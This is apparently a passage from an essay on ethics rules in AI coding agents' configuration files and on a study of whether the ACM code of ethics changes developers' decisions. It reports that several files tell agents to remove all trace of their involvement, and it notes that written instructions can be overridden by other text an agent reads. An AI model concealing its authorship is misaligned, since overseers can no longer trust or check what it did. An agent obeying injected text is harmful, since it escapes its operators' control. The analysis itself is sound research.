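Of the 95 files sampled for accountability, 57 require approval before the agent acts, but only 15 call for a person to review the output. Someone who approves dozens of actions a day may stop reading them, and will still get the blame when one goes wrong. FRA found that providers and deployers also rely heavily on human oversight, and warns that people tend to trust a system's output too much. In both cases, "accountability" specifies who must act, but not whether that person has the time or knowledge to prevent the harm.

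Some projects have opposing rules on transparency. Of 15 files that address whether to credit AI for its contributions, 6 require the agent to remove any trace of its involvement.

Some of the most exact rules came from the rarest principle. One project limits agents to 10 proposed changes per day for each person operating them, so that human reviewers can keep up. Another, which makes a flight computer for gliders, tells the agent to avoid designs that keep the pilot staring at the screen. Both rules make clear who could be harmed and what the agent must do about it, and neither needed a long document.

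Nobody tested whether the agents follow the instructions in these files. Only 1.4 percent of the files with ethics-related content were of a type that can enforce a rule automatically, for example by blocking a destructive command. The rest mostly rely on the agent following written instructions, which other text it reads can override.

### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

People can ignore written instructions too. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the experiment that Munn cites, in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short ethical scenarios. Telling participants to consider the ACM's code made no discernible difference to their decisions.

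The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the control group made up half of the participants, each group had 84 people. Suppose half of the control group chose the more ethical option in a scenario. The researchers would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the code raised that share to about 71 percent. Combining the 11 scenarios makes smaller effects easier to detect, but the experiment could still have missed a small benefit. The participants also considered the code only once, in a test, whereas Seger's defence of principles is about what professionals absorb over years.

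The more important limit for the question of neglected harm is that each scenario presented participants with the dilemma. They had to decide what to do about a problem, but they didn't have to notice that somebody might get hurt. The result therefore counts against the hope that a code improves behaviour, but it hardly tests whether a list of principles makes people overlook a victim. It also counts against critics who think codes distort decisions, since the code left decisions unchanged.

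Some researchers have given up on using general codes to guide particular decisions. *Ethics by Configuration* cites Gogoll and colleagues (2021), who argue that development teams should instead deliberate about the ethics of their own product. They offer an argument rather than a further experiment, and a team can deliberate at length without considering the people its product might harm.

Researchers could compare the effects of principles and records of past injuries more easily on coding agents than on human teams, because they can give the same agent the same task hundreds of times and change only the instructions. *Ethics by Configuration* recommends building tests of whether ethical instructions change what agents do. If agents told to be fair while building a benefits system translated the buttons but checked error rates less often than agents given no ethical instruction, the label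 would have drawn their attention away from a harm. Showing that people make the same mistake would still take a separate study.
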